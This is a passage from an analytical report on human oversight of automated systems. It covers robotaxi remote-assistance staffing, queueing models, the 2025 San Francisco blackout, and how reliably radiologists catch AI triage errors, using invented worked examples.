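Drivers who are already in the car respond fastest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from an automated system. The largest collection of published experiments it cites covers 520 takeover cases, in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the request to their first conscious steering or braking. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

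The average is a poor basis for a time limit because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers need two seconds and one needs twelve, the average is three seconds, and a three-second limit is too short for the tenth driver. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. They warn against setting too long a limit, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

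A first movement of the steering wheel also doesn't prove that the driver understands what is happening. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven, but were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds.

Remote operators have a harder job because they usually start with no knowledge of the scene. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that they also perceive it indirectly and with a delay, and that their response reaches the vehicle after a further delay. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reconstruct the positions of cars on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. Ten seconds is therefore a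 fair assumption for a simple traffic scene but too short for a complicated one.

They also cite field trials in which remote operators helped semi-autonomous vehicles on different kinds of terrain. The operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned course had failed, but 162 seconds when it gave no cause. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 400 metres in the shorter time and more than two kilometres in the longer. The trials did not take place on roads, so the exact times may differ there, but a large gap is plausible anywhere. Including the suspected cause in a request could save far more time than improving the network.

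The operator's interface also affects how long requests wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of remotely guiding cars through road works. Operators left requests unattended for less time overall when they planned a path than when they used a trajectory-based method. They responded more slowly when they had more vehicles to look after.

Even with a good screen, a person will often need more time than a moving car allows. The practical solution is to make the car safe first, which increases $T_{\text{harm}}$. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the car notifies the operator while it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to the least dangerous state possible, usually a standstill. The operator takes over only once the car is in a safe state. Similarly, a scanner could list a patient as urgent until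 a radiologist responds.

### Four ways to involve a person

Device makers can choose among four basic designs, which differ most in what happens if nobody answers. The scanner examples are invented.

| Design | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | The scanner withholds the triage category until a radiologist confirms it | The patient has no category |
| Act unless vetoed | The scanner moves a patient down the list after ten minutes unless a radiologist objects | The patient moves down |
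| Act and review later | The scanner raises an alarm immediately, and a radiologist checks it that evening | The alarm has already sounded |
| Rely on a person on site | The radiographer accepts or overrules the category at the bedside | The radiographer decides without outside help |

Requiring a person's approval suits cases where a delay does little harm. If a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls while picking up a passenger, it stops and sends a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another. May Mobility's staff likewise suggest or approve manoeuvres that could take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour.

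Reviewers need enough time to use a veto. A reviewer who takes 29 seconds to understand a case can't veto an action the device takes after 20. A reviewer who doesn't respond may have agreed, been busy or never received the request. The device should at least wait for confirmation that someone has opened the request, which makes vetoes a poor choice for unreliable connections.

People can review an emergency braking decision only afterwards, which can improve the software but is too late to protect the person in front of the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

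A person on site needs no network connection and can see the patient or feel the car move. But unless she is watching constantly, she still depends on a timely warning. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars requested a takeover an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane, too late for almost anyone to respond safely.

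One device can use several designs. The scanner could raise a patient's urgency immediately and let a person review the change later, but wait for approval before lowering it, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

### Advice and direct control

When a Waymo car sends a request, an available agent answers it, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. Agents don't watch the cars continuously. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and, according to the company, resolves most requests before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, the company had never used this tool outside training.

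Tesla's remote operators can do more. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey (2026), an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets operators move a car out of a bad position without waiting for first responders or Tesla's field staff.

Network delay matters much more under direct control, because every correction has to cross the network. Assume a delay of 250 milliseconds each way. At 10 mph, the car travels 2.2 metres between when an obstacle appears and when the operator's braking takes effect, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 50 km/h, it would travel 6.9 metres. Tesla's speed limit is therefore sensible. But outsiders can't check how rare the last resort is, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene.

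Remote advice can also be dangerous, although the companies stress that their cars can reject it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, without crashing.

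A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main cause, though Markey's office suggests it may have given the agent outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, and the bus was standing still with its signals on, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene.

The more basic problem is that a car can reject advice only if it has other evidence against it. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but this car needed help with the very fact that the agent got wrong. A safer design would keep the car where it was if the agent answered "Yes", and would require a second agent to confirm a "No" before the car could pass the bus.

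### When no answer arrives

Every device that refers cases to a person needs a fallback action for when no answer arrives in time. The fallback has to work without the network, and the device has to start it early enough to finish in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h will reach a closed lane 200 metres ahead in 14.4 seconds. If it needs four seconds to pull over, the person has 10.4 seconds to answer.

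An answer that arrives after this deadline may no longer fit the scene, so each answer should have an expiry time. May Mobility's system, for example, blocks expired commands.

The companies describe similar fallbacks. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, and Aurora's driverless trucks might leave the freeway if nobody responds to a request. Markey's office points out that these fallbacks assume the vehicle can reach a safe place without the guidance it has just requested. That assumption is reasonable if the car needs help finding a delivery entrance, but much weaker if it needs help identifying which part of the road is open.

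Stopping immediately is simpler but not always safe. A stationary car may be hit from behind on a fast road or trap other vehicles in a tunnel. Mutzenich and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether a car should stop in a line of traffic. Stopped cars can also get in the way during an emergency, as they reportedly did during a San Francisco blackout (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). The fallback should therefore depend on where the car is. A car on a level crossing, for instance, should clear the tracks before it stops.

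The scanner has no safe fallback comparable to a vehicle stopping at the roadside. If it marks every unanswered scan as urgent and only one patient in ten is urgent, then for every 100 unanswered scans, 90 other patients compete with the ten who need help first. If it uses the model's category instead, it relies on an answer that was already judged too uncertain to use.

Referring a scan can still be worthwhile when an answer may not arrive. In the earlier example, the loss was 150 units for keeping the scan and 70 for a successful referral. If no answer arrives and the scanner falls back on the model's category, the loss is 170, because the patient has also waited. Referral is therefore better if the chance of an answer is above 20%. When the scanner falls back, the screen should state that no radiologist has seen the scan, so that the ambulance crew doesn't mistake the model's category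 for a confirmed one.

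## How many devices a team can supervise

Whether a referred case gets an answer in time depends largely on how many other devices need one at that moment. A company with 3,000 cars doesn't need 3,000 remote agents, because most cars need no help most of the time. But a small team supervising a large fleet falls behind when many devices need help at once.

### The average load

A team's average load is the number of devices, times the requests each one sends, times the time it takes to handle a request:

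$$a = N \times r \times h$$

If $r$ is in requests per hour and $h$ is in hours, $a$ is the average number of people busy at any moment.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The company doesn't disclose how often its agents intervene, so the rates below are invented. Suppose each car sends one request every two hours and an agent needs two minutes to handle it. The fleet then sends 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 50 of the 70 agents busy.

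The same calculation applies to the X-ray scanners, which take 40,000 X-rays a day. If they refer 5% of these to a radiologist and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 67 hours a day. That requires almost three radiologists on duty at all times.

### How long requests wait

Requests don't arrive evenly, so a team needs more people than its average load. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang studied this problem for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. The formula now called Erlang C gives the probability that a request has to wait because all $c$ agents are busy:

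$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

Requests that have to wait reach an agent after $h/(c-a)$ on average. The table gives the results for a load of 50.

| Agents on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 71% | 0.5% | 6 seconds |
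| 60 | 83% | 12% | 12 seconds |
| 55 | 91% | 38% | 24 seconds |
| 52 | 96% | 70% | 60 seconds |

With 70 agents, only about seven of the 1,500 requests each hour have to wait. Although 20 of the agents are idle, cutting 18 of them would make most requests wait.

Breaks reduce a team's capacity just as staff cuts do. To calculate how many robot arms one person can manage, *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) multiplies the operator's working speed by the share of time she is available. If Waymo's agents spent a seventh of their time on duty away from their screens, 70 agents would do the work of 60.

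Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any agent can take any request from a single queue, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. If the agents were split into seven separate groups of ten, each serving a seventh of the fleet, 24% of requests would have to wait, compared with 0.5% with a single queue. But with a shared queue, a problem in one city can delay answers to cars everywhere else.

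The formula works only if the load is below the number of agents. Suppose requests triple to 4,500 an hour. The 70 agents can answer 2,100 an hour, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour at first. This growth slows as cars get stuck, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. Even so, more than 300 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the queue would level off at about 1,500 cars, half the fleet, if none resolved its problem alone.

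### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots use a simpler estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on neglect time, which is how long a robot can do without attention before its performance falls too low. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

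If a car can drive for 120 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, the fan-out is 122/2, or 61 cars per agent. The fleet of 3,000 would need about 49 agents, almost the same as the average load.

Experiments with robots usually give much lower numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to twelve. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs that needed about five seconds of attention, and the others took 38 to 51 seconds. That works out at roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot. These numbers depend so much on the task that a regulator couldn't sensibly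 use them to set a limit for cars or scanners.

Fan-out is also an average that assumes robots need attention one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would occupy a shared operator for only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts arrive at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state the further assumption that robots in a team perform independent tasks.

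### When devices need help together

The weakest assumption in all these estimates is that devices run into problems independently. Devices that run the same model tend to have trouble with the same things, so a storm, a software update or a new kind of road sign can cause problems for hundreds of cars on the same afternoon.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out what happens when requests arrive in batches. In a simple case from their paper, with batches of $n$ requests and enough staff to start on all of them immediately, the number of people busy has a standard deviation of

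$$\sqrt{\frac{a(n+1)}{2}}$$

When requests arrive singly and the average load is 50, the standard deviation of the load is about 7. A team of 70 is then almost three standard deviations above the average, which is a comfortable margin. If requests arrive in batches of ten with the same average load, the standard deviation is about 17, and the same margin would require a team of about 97.

In the system they study, each batch comes from a single car. Software simulates many situations the car might soon face and sends them to several people at once. But they suggest that rapid bursts of separate requests may have a similar effect, and such bursts are closer to what a fleet would produce in a storm.

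Daw and colleagues also found that doubling the size of the batches doubles the staff a centre needs, while doubling the number of batches takes less than twice as many people. If Waymo's fleet doubled to 6,000 cars with independent requests, 128 agents would provide the same service as 70 do for 3,000, so a company could reasonably decide to hire more slowly than it adds cars. But if each city has twice as many cars, a local emergency will produce twice as many requests at once, which makes it risky to plan staffing for a growing fleet from its ordinary days.

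The scanners have the same weakness. Suppose a software update makes every image slightly darker, and the share that the model reads with low confidence rises from 5% to 50%. The hospitals would then need 28 radiologists on duty at all times instead of three. They couldn't borrow radiologists from each other, because every hospital would have the same shortage.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, however, a car first sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

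Most crossings went well. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its public account of the outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual and agents took longer to answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and tried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

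Five quiet hours followed by a rapid breakdown fit what one would expect when a queue passes its capacity. Part of the fleet alone could have caused the surge. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In the invented example, if 829 cars requested confirmation every 15 minutes and the other 2,171 kept to the normal rate, the team would receive about 4,400 requests an hour, nearly three times the usual number.

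The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo apologised. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports testimony from the head of the city's emergency department that her dispatchers had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent long periods on hold.

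*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, gives the times. The ambulance set out at 5:14 pm, and staff first called Waymo about the car blocking it at 5:28. At 5:55, they were still asking when a field team would arrive. The 31 calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

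Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This was probably the worst part of the failure, because the city needed the hotline most when the cars were stuck. Waymo's figure of 70 agents includes the team that coordinates with emergency responders, so the hotline has no separate team of that size.

The blackout may not have been the only cause. SFMTA describes an afternoon in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

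### How many cars got stuck

SFCTA's summary reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the blackout, and Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 became inoperable. Neither figure can be right if only 829 robotaxis were in the area. Both almost certainly come from Waymo's count of stops, which can include several stops by the same car.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm |
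| 1,593 | Stops there of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help, by the CPUC's definition |
| About 63 | Stops that ended when someone retrieved the car manually |
| 42 | Incidents reported to the city between 2 pm and midnight, with repeated reports of the same incident merged |

That is an average of 1.9 stops per car. Waymo never said how many different cars stopped, but the number can't exceed 829 in that area and period.

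The 1,593 stops are also an imperfect measure of harm. Waymo points out that they include stops for ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one, and a car that eventually drives on may already have held up an ambulance.

The figures for cars moved by hand are closer than they seem. SFMTA used Waymo's percentage to estimate up to 64, and the figure given at the hearing was at least 63. Waymo's total includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records showed at least four such incidents. SFMTA thinks its own counts are too low because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It had recorded six incidents of all kinds on the previous Saturday.

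### Fewer requests or less oversight?

Waymo's main remedy was to let its cars request confirmation less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. It also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in such requests.

There is a good engineering case for this. The cars could already cross a dark junction, and a car that waits in the middle of one is a hazard. By the deferral rule in the previous section, a device should refer fewer cases when waiting does more harm, so a confirmation rule that suits a ten-second wait doesn't suit a half-hour one. Waymo also kept people involved. Someone who marks a blackout makes one decision for hundreds of cars, and can see the whole city rather than the single junction an agent sees.

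The objection to this change is that Waymo removed a safety check because it had too few people to carry it out. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new and is now adapting them to its current scale, but having more cars doesn't make any single crossing safer. Blackouts are also unusual, with police directing traffic and impatient drivers pushing through, and if the software makes a mistake in those conditions, every car can repeat it.

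Which case is stronger depends mostly on how often an agent stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo's two accounts leave out. Suppose the cars sent 2,000 requests during the blackout. Removing the check would lead to two unsafe crossings if agents prevented one in every 1,000 requests, or 40 if they prevented one in every 50.

Reducing the requests was reasonable on the published evidence, but Waymo should have shown that the old confirmations rarely changed anything. It could also keep requesting confirmation at a random 5% of the crossings that used to require it, which would give it continuing evidence about whether its cars still need the check. In the tripled example, this would add only 150 requests an hour, and the team can spare time for 600.

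### Four ways to handle a surge

**Reserve staff** keep the existing checks in place, but they are expensive. In the tripled example, even 150 agents would have no time to spare, so the company would need more than twice its usual team for an event that might happen once a year. People on call cost less but arrive late. If 90 reserves logged in half an hour after the surge began, about 800 cars would already be waiting, and clearing the queue would take about another 45 minutes. Even so, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

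**Grouping requests** means an agent answers once for several devices. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that sending one command to many robots reduces the time each one takes. This might have worked well in San Francisco, because the cars got stuck in clusters. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes six stuck cars at Fisherman's Wharf and seven at Alamo Square. If one answer served six cars, the 3,000 extra requests an hour would become 500, and the total would fall to 2,000, which would just fit the team's capacity.

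But a wrong answer would also reach all six cars. In the school bus incident in Austin, the remote agent's mistake misled only one car. Agents should therefore give one shared answer only to questions about the location, such as whether the traffic signals are dark, and leave each car to check its own path.

Priority rules don't increase the number of requests a team can answer, but they let it choose which ones wait. If 5% of the 4,500 requests an hour came from cars in the way of emergency vehicles, agents could answer those 225 within seconds, while the others would wait longer. A car may not detect an ambulance stuck two streets behind it, so the rule depends on somebody answering the hotline.

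The order also matters because agents may have to free particular cars first. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

**Fleet-wide decisions**, such as suspending the service or marking a blackout, take about as much work for 3,000 cars as for 30. The other three remedies get harder as the fleet grows. But fleet-wide decisions have to be made early. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble.

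Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after the surge, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Stopping new rides doesn't clear the cars already on the street. According to GSMinfo, Waymo acted after the mayor demanded the suspension in a message to one of its chief executives, which suggests that nobody inside the company had a clear rule for when to suspend service.

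Suspending a service also does harm, because it strands passengers and may remove transport when people need it to leave an area. An unnecessary suspension still does much less harm than a blocked fire engine. For large emergencies, a company should probably rely on an early fleet-wide decision, with priority rules for the cars still on the road, and keep its reserve staff for smaller surges.

### Later incidents and rules in 2026

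Other events have since affected many Waymo cars at once. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026 and several cars blocked junctions. Waymo again paused its service there only after cars had got stuck, although this time the weather was the cause.

A larger team doesn't help if the cars don't detect when they need help. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles later banned the company's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active work zones (СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026)). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

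That month, Waymo also recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. There is no evidence that the reduction in confirmation requests caused these problems. But police also directed traffic by hand during the blackout, so the recall gives some support to the view that the cars still needed the check at such junctions.

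Regulators have so far paid more attention to emergency plans than to staffing. In February, SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises with public agencies to test them. The city can't impose these requirements itself because the state regulates robotaxis. CPUC staff also asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during disruptions, which the company supplied in May, according to an August letter (CPUC, 2026). Cummings and Koopman would go further and require additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

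One agent for 43 cars can be plenty on a normal day but far too few in a blackout. A drill would therefore be a better permit condition than a fixed ratio of agents to cars, though a ratio would be easy to check. The regulator could have every car in one city send a simulated request within the same ten minutes, then measure how long the slowest answers take, whether someone picks up the hotline, and how soon a person with the authority to stop the service does so.

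## How reliably reviewers catch errors

A company can have enough staff to answer every request within seconds and still give wrong answers. Adding a reviewer can make a decision worse, because she may overturn a correct answer. She may also approve a wrong one, and most cases never reach her.

### Errors that remain after review

Suppose a larger version of the X-ray network takes 100,000 images a day and the model misreads 1,000 of them. The system flags 2,000 images for review, including 600 of the misread ones. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 5% of the 1,400 correct answers. The number of errors left is

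$$\underbrace{1{,}000-600}_{\text{never flagged}}+\underbrace{0.20\times 600}_{\text{wrongly approved}}+\underbrace{0.05\times 1{,}400}_{\text{wrongly overturned}}=400+120+70=590$$

Review removes 41% of the errors. Better reviewers would remove more, but they could not correct the 400 errors that the deferral rule never flagged. Most of these are wrong answers that the system gave with high confidence.

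| Arrangement | Images reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review as described | 2,000 | 590 |
| Reviewers correct 95% of the errors they see | 2,000 | 500 |
| Reviewers make no mistakes | 2,000 | 400 |
| The system flags more images and catches 800 errors, with the original reviewers | 4,000 | 520 |
| The original reviewers check every image | 100,000 | 5,150 |

At these rates, having people check every image would create more errors than it fixed, because they would overturn 5% of the 99,000 correct answers, adding 4,950 errors. They would probably overturn a smaller share on easy images, but the overall rate would have to fall below about 0.8% before checking every image reduced the total number of errors.

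### Automation bias

The assumption that reviewers correct 80% of errors may be too high if they see the model's answer first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. A radiologist who approves a wrong triage category makes an error of commission, and a radiographer who overlooks a collapsed lung because the scanner raised no alarm makes an error of omission.

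Reviewers can be far less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

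If the X-ray reviewers corrected only 45.5% of the errors they saw, 797 errors would remain instead of 590. If they corrected 19.8%, 951 would remain, and the review would achieve almost nothing. The AI in the experiment was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures aren't a forecast.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate such advice. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only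 the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, though the evidence is inconsistent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that wrong estimates lowered the share of cases that radiology residents managed correctly from 84.0% to 67.3%, while advanced residents' diagnostic accuracy held steady. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, found that false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

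*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result. Radiologists in their own hospitals may therefore do better than the worst results in these studies. But Dratsch's readers were also radiologists looking at mammograms, and even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

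Reviewers also catch some types of error more reliably than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of a table, and only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to notice. Marking partly collapsed lungs as non-urgent, as one hospital does, is this harder kind of error, because the output looks normal to someone who doesn't know the correct rule.

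### Vigilance and rare findings

Vigilance, the ability to stay attentive to rare events, tends to decline the longer someone watches. Radiologists face this problem even without AI. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show disease, and spending most of the day on normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one.

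People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. A remote reviewer who receives a scan with the question "Is this lung collapsed?" could overlook a broken rib in the same way.

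Searching for the 400 unflagged errors by hand would strain anyone's attention, because they are spread over 98,000 images, or one in every 245. At two minutes per image, a radiologist would work for more than eight hours to come across one error. If she wrongly overturned 5% of the correct answers, she would introduce about 12 new errors for each one she had a chance to correct.

### When people and AI do better together

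*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that adding a reviewer does not always help. The meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

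The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

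Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found an average loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as triage categories, and an average gain of 0.19 on tasks where people created content, although that gain could be due to chance.

This is a reason to choose carefully which cases people review, rather than to remove the reviewers. In the X-ray example, the model is right on 99% of all images but on only 70% of those it flags. Review raises accuracy on the flagged images to 90.5%. A good flagging system sends people the cases they are likely to judge better than the model would, which is where the meta-analysis found gains. If models have improved faster than reviewers since 2023, there may now be fewer such cases.

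Breast screening provides the best evidence from real clinics. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and chose whether each scan needed one reader or two. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false positives and cut the radiologists' workload by 44%, according to the ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it.

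The trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but not that the combination beats AI alone, because no group of women had their scans read only by the AI.

Reviewers can correct an AI's errors more often than a person's and still be less accurate overall. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

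### What reviewers at a distance lack

Most of these experiments gave the reviewer the whole case, but a radiologist who checks scans from an ambulance may get only a compressed image and the model's answer, without seeing that the patient is struggling to breathe. Privacy rules may also keep the radiologist from seeing the patient's history. Missing evidence could increase automation bias because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently.

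Different local practices make it harder to tell what counts as an error. In the earlier example, radiologists at hospital A call 90% of borderline scans urgent, while those at hospital B call 10% urgent. If a model matched B's practice perfectly and a radiologist from A reviewed its answers on 100 borderline scans from B, she would change at least 80 of them. Hospital A would count most of these changes as corrections, but B would count them as mistakes.

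Equipment and patients also differ between sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data differed from the earlier test data. A reviewer who has learned when to distrust a model at one hospital may have to learn this again at another.

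Remote reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants got explanations from the AI but didn't learn the correct answers, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they got both, the combination tended to do better, by 0.3, though the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

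None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The pattern is still a good reason to send confirmed diagnoses back to the radiologist who reviewed the scan. This is awkward in a distributed system because the diagnosis is usually in another institution's records.

### Predictions from two institutions

Reviewers have the least to go on in vertical federated inference, where one prediction combines facts that different institutions hold about the same person. Suppose a hospital holds a patient's X-ray and a network of family doctors holds her medical history. Each institution's model produces a score, and a coordinator turns the two into a probability that the case is urgent:

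$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{hospital}}+s_{\text{doctors}})}}$$

The hospital's score of 1.2 and the doctors' score of −3.0 together give a probability of 14%. If the doctors' score were a neutral 0, the probability would be 77%. A radiologist at the hospital can see the worrying image and the 14%, but not the medical history that lowered the probability.

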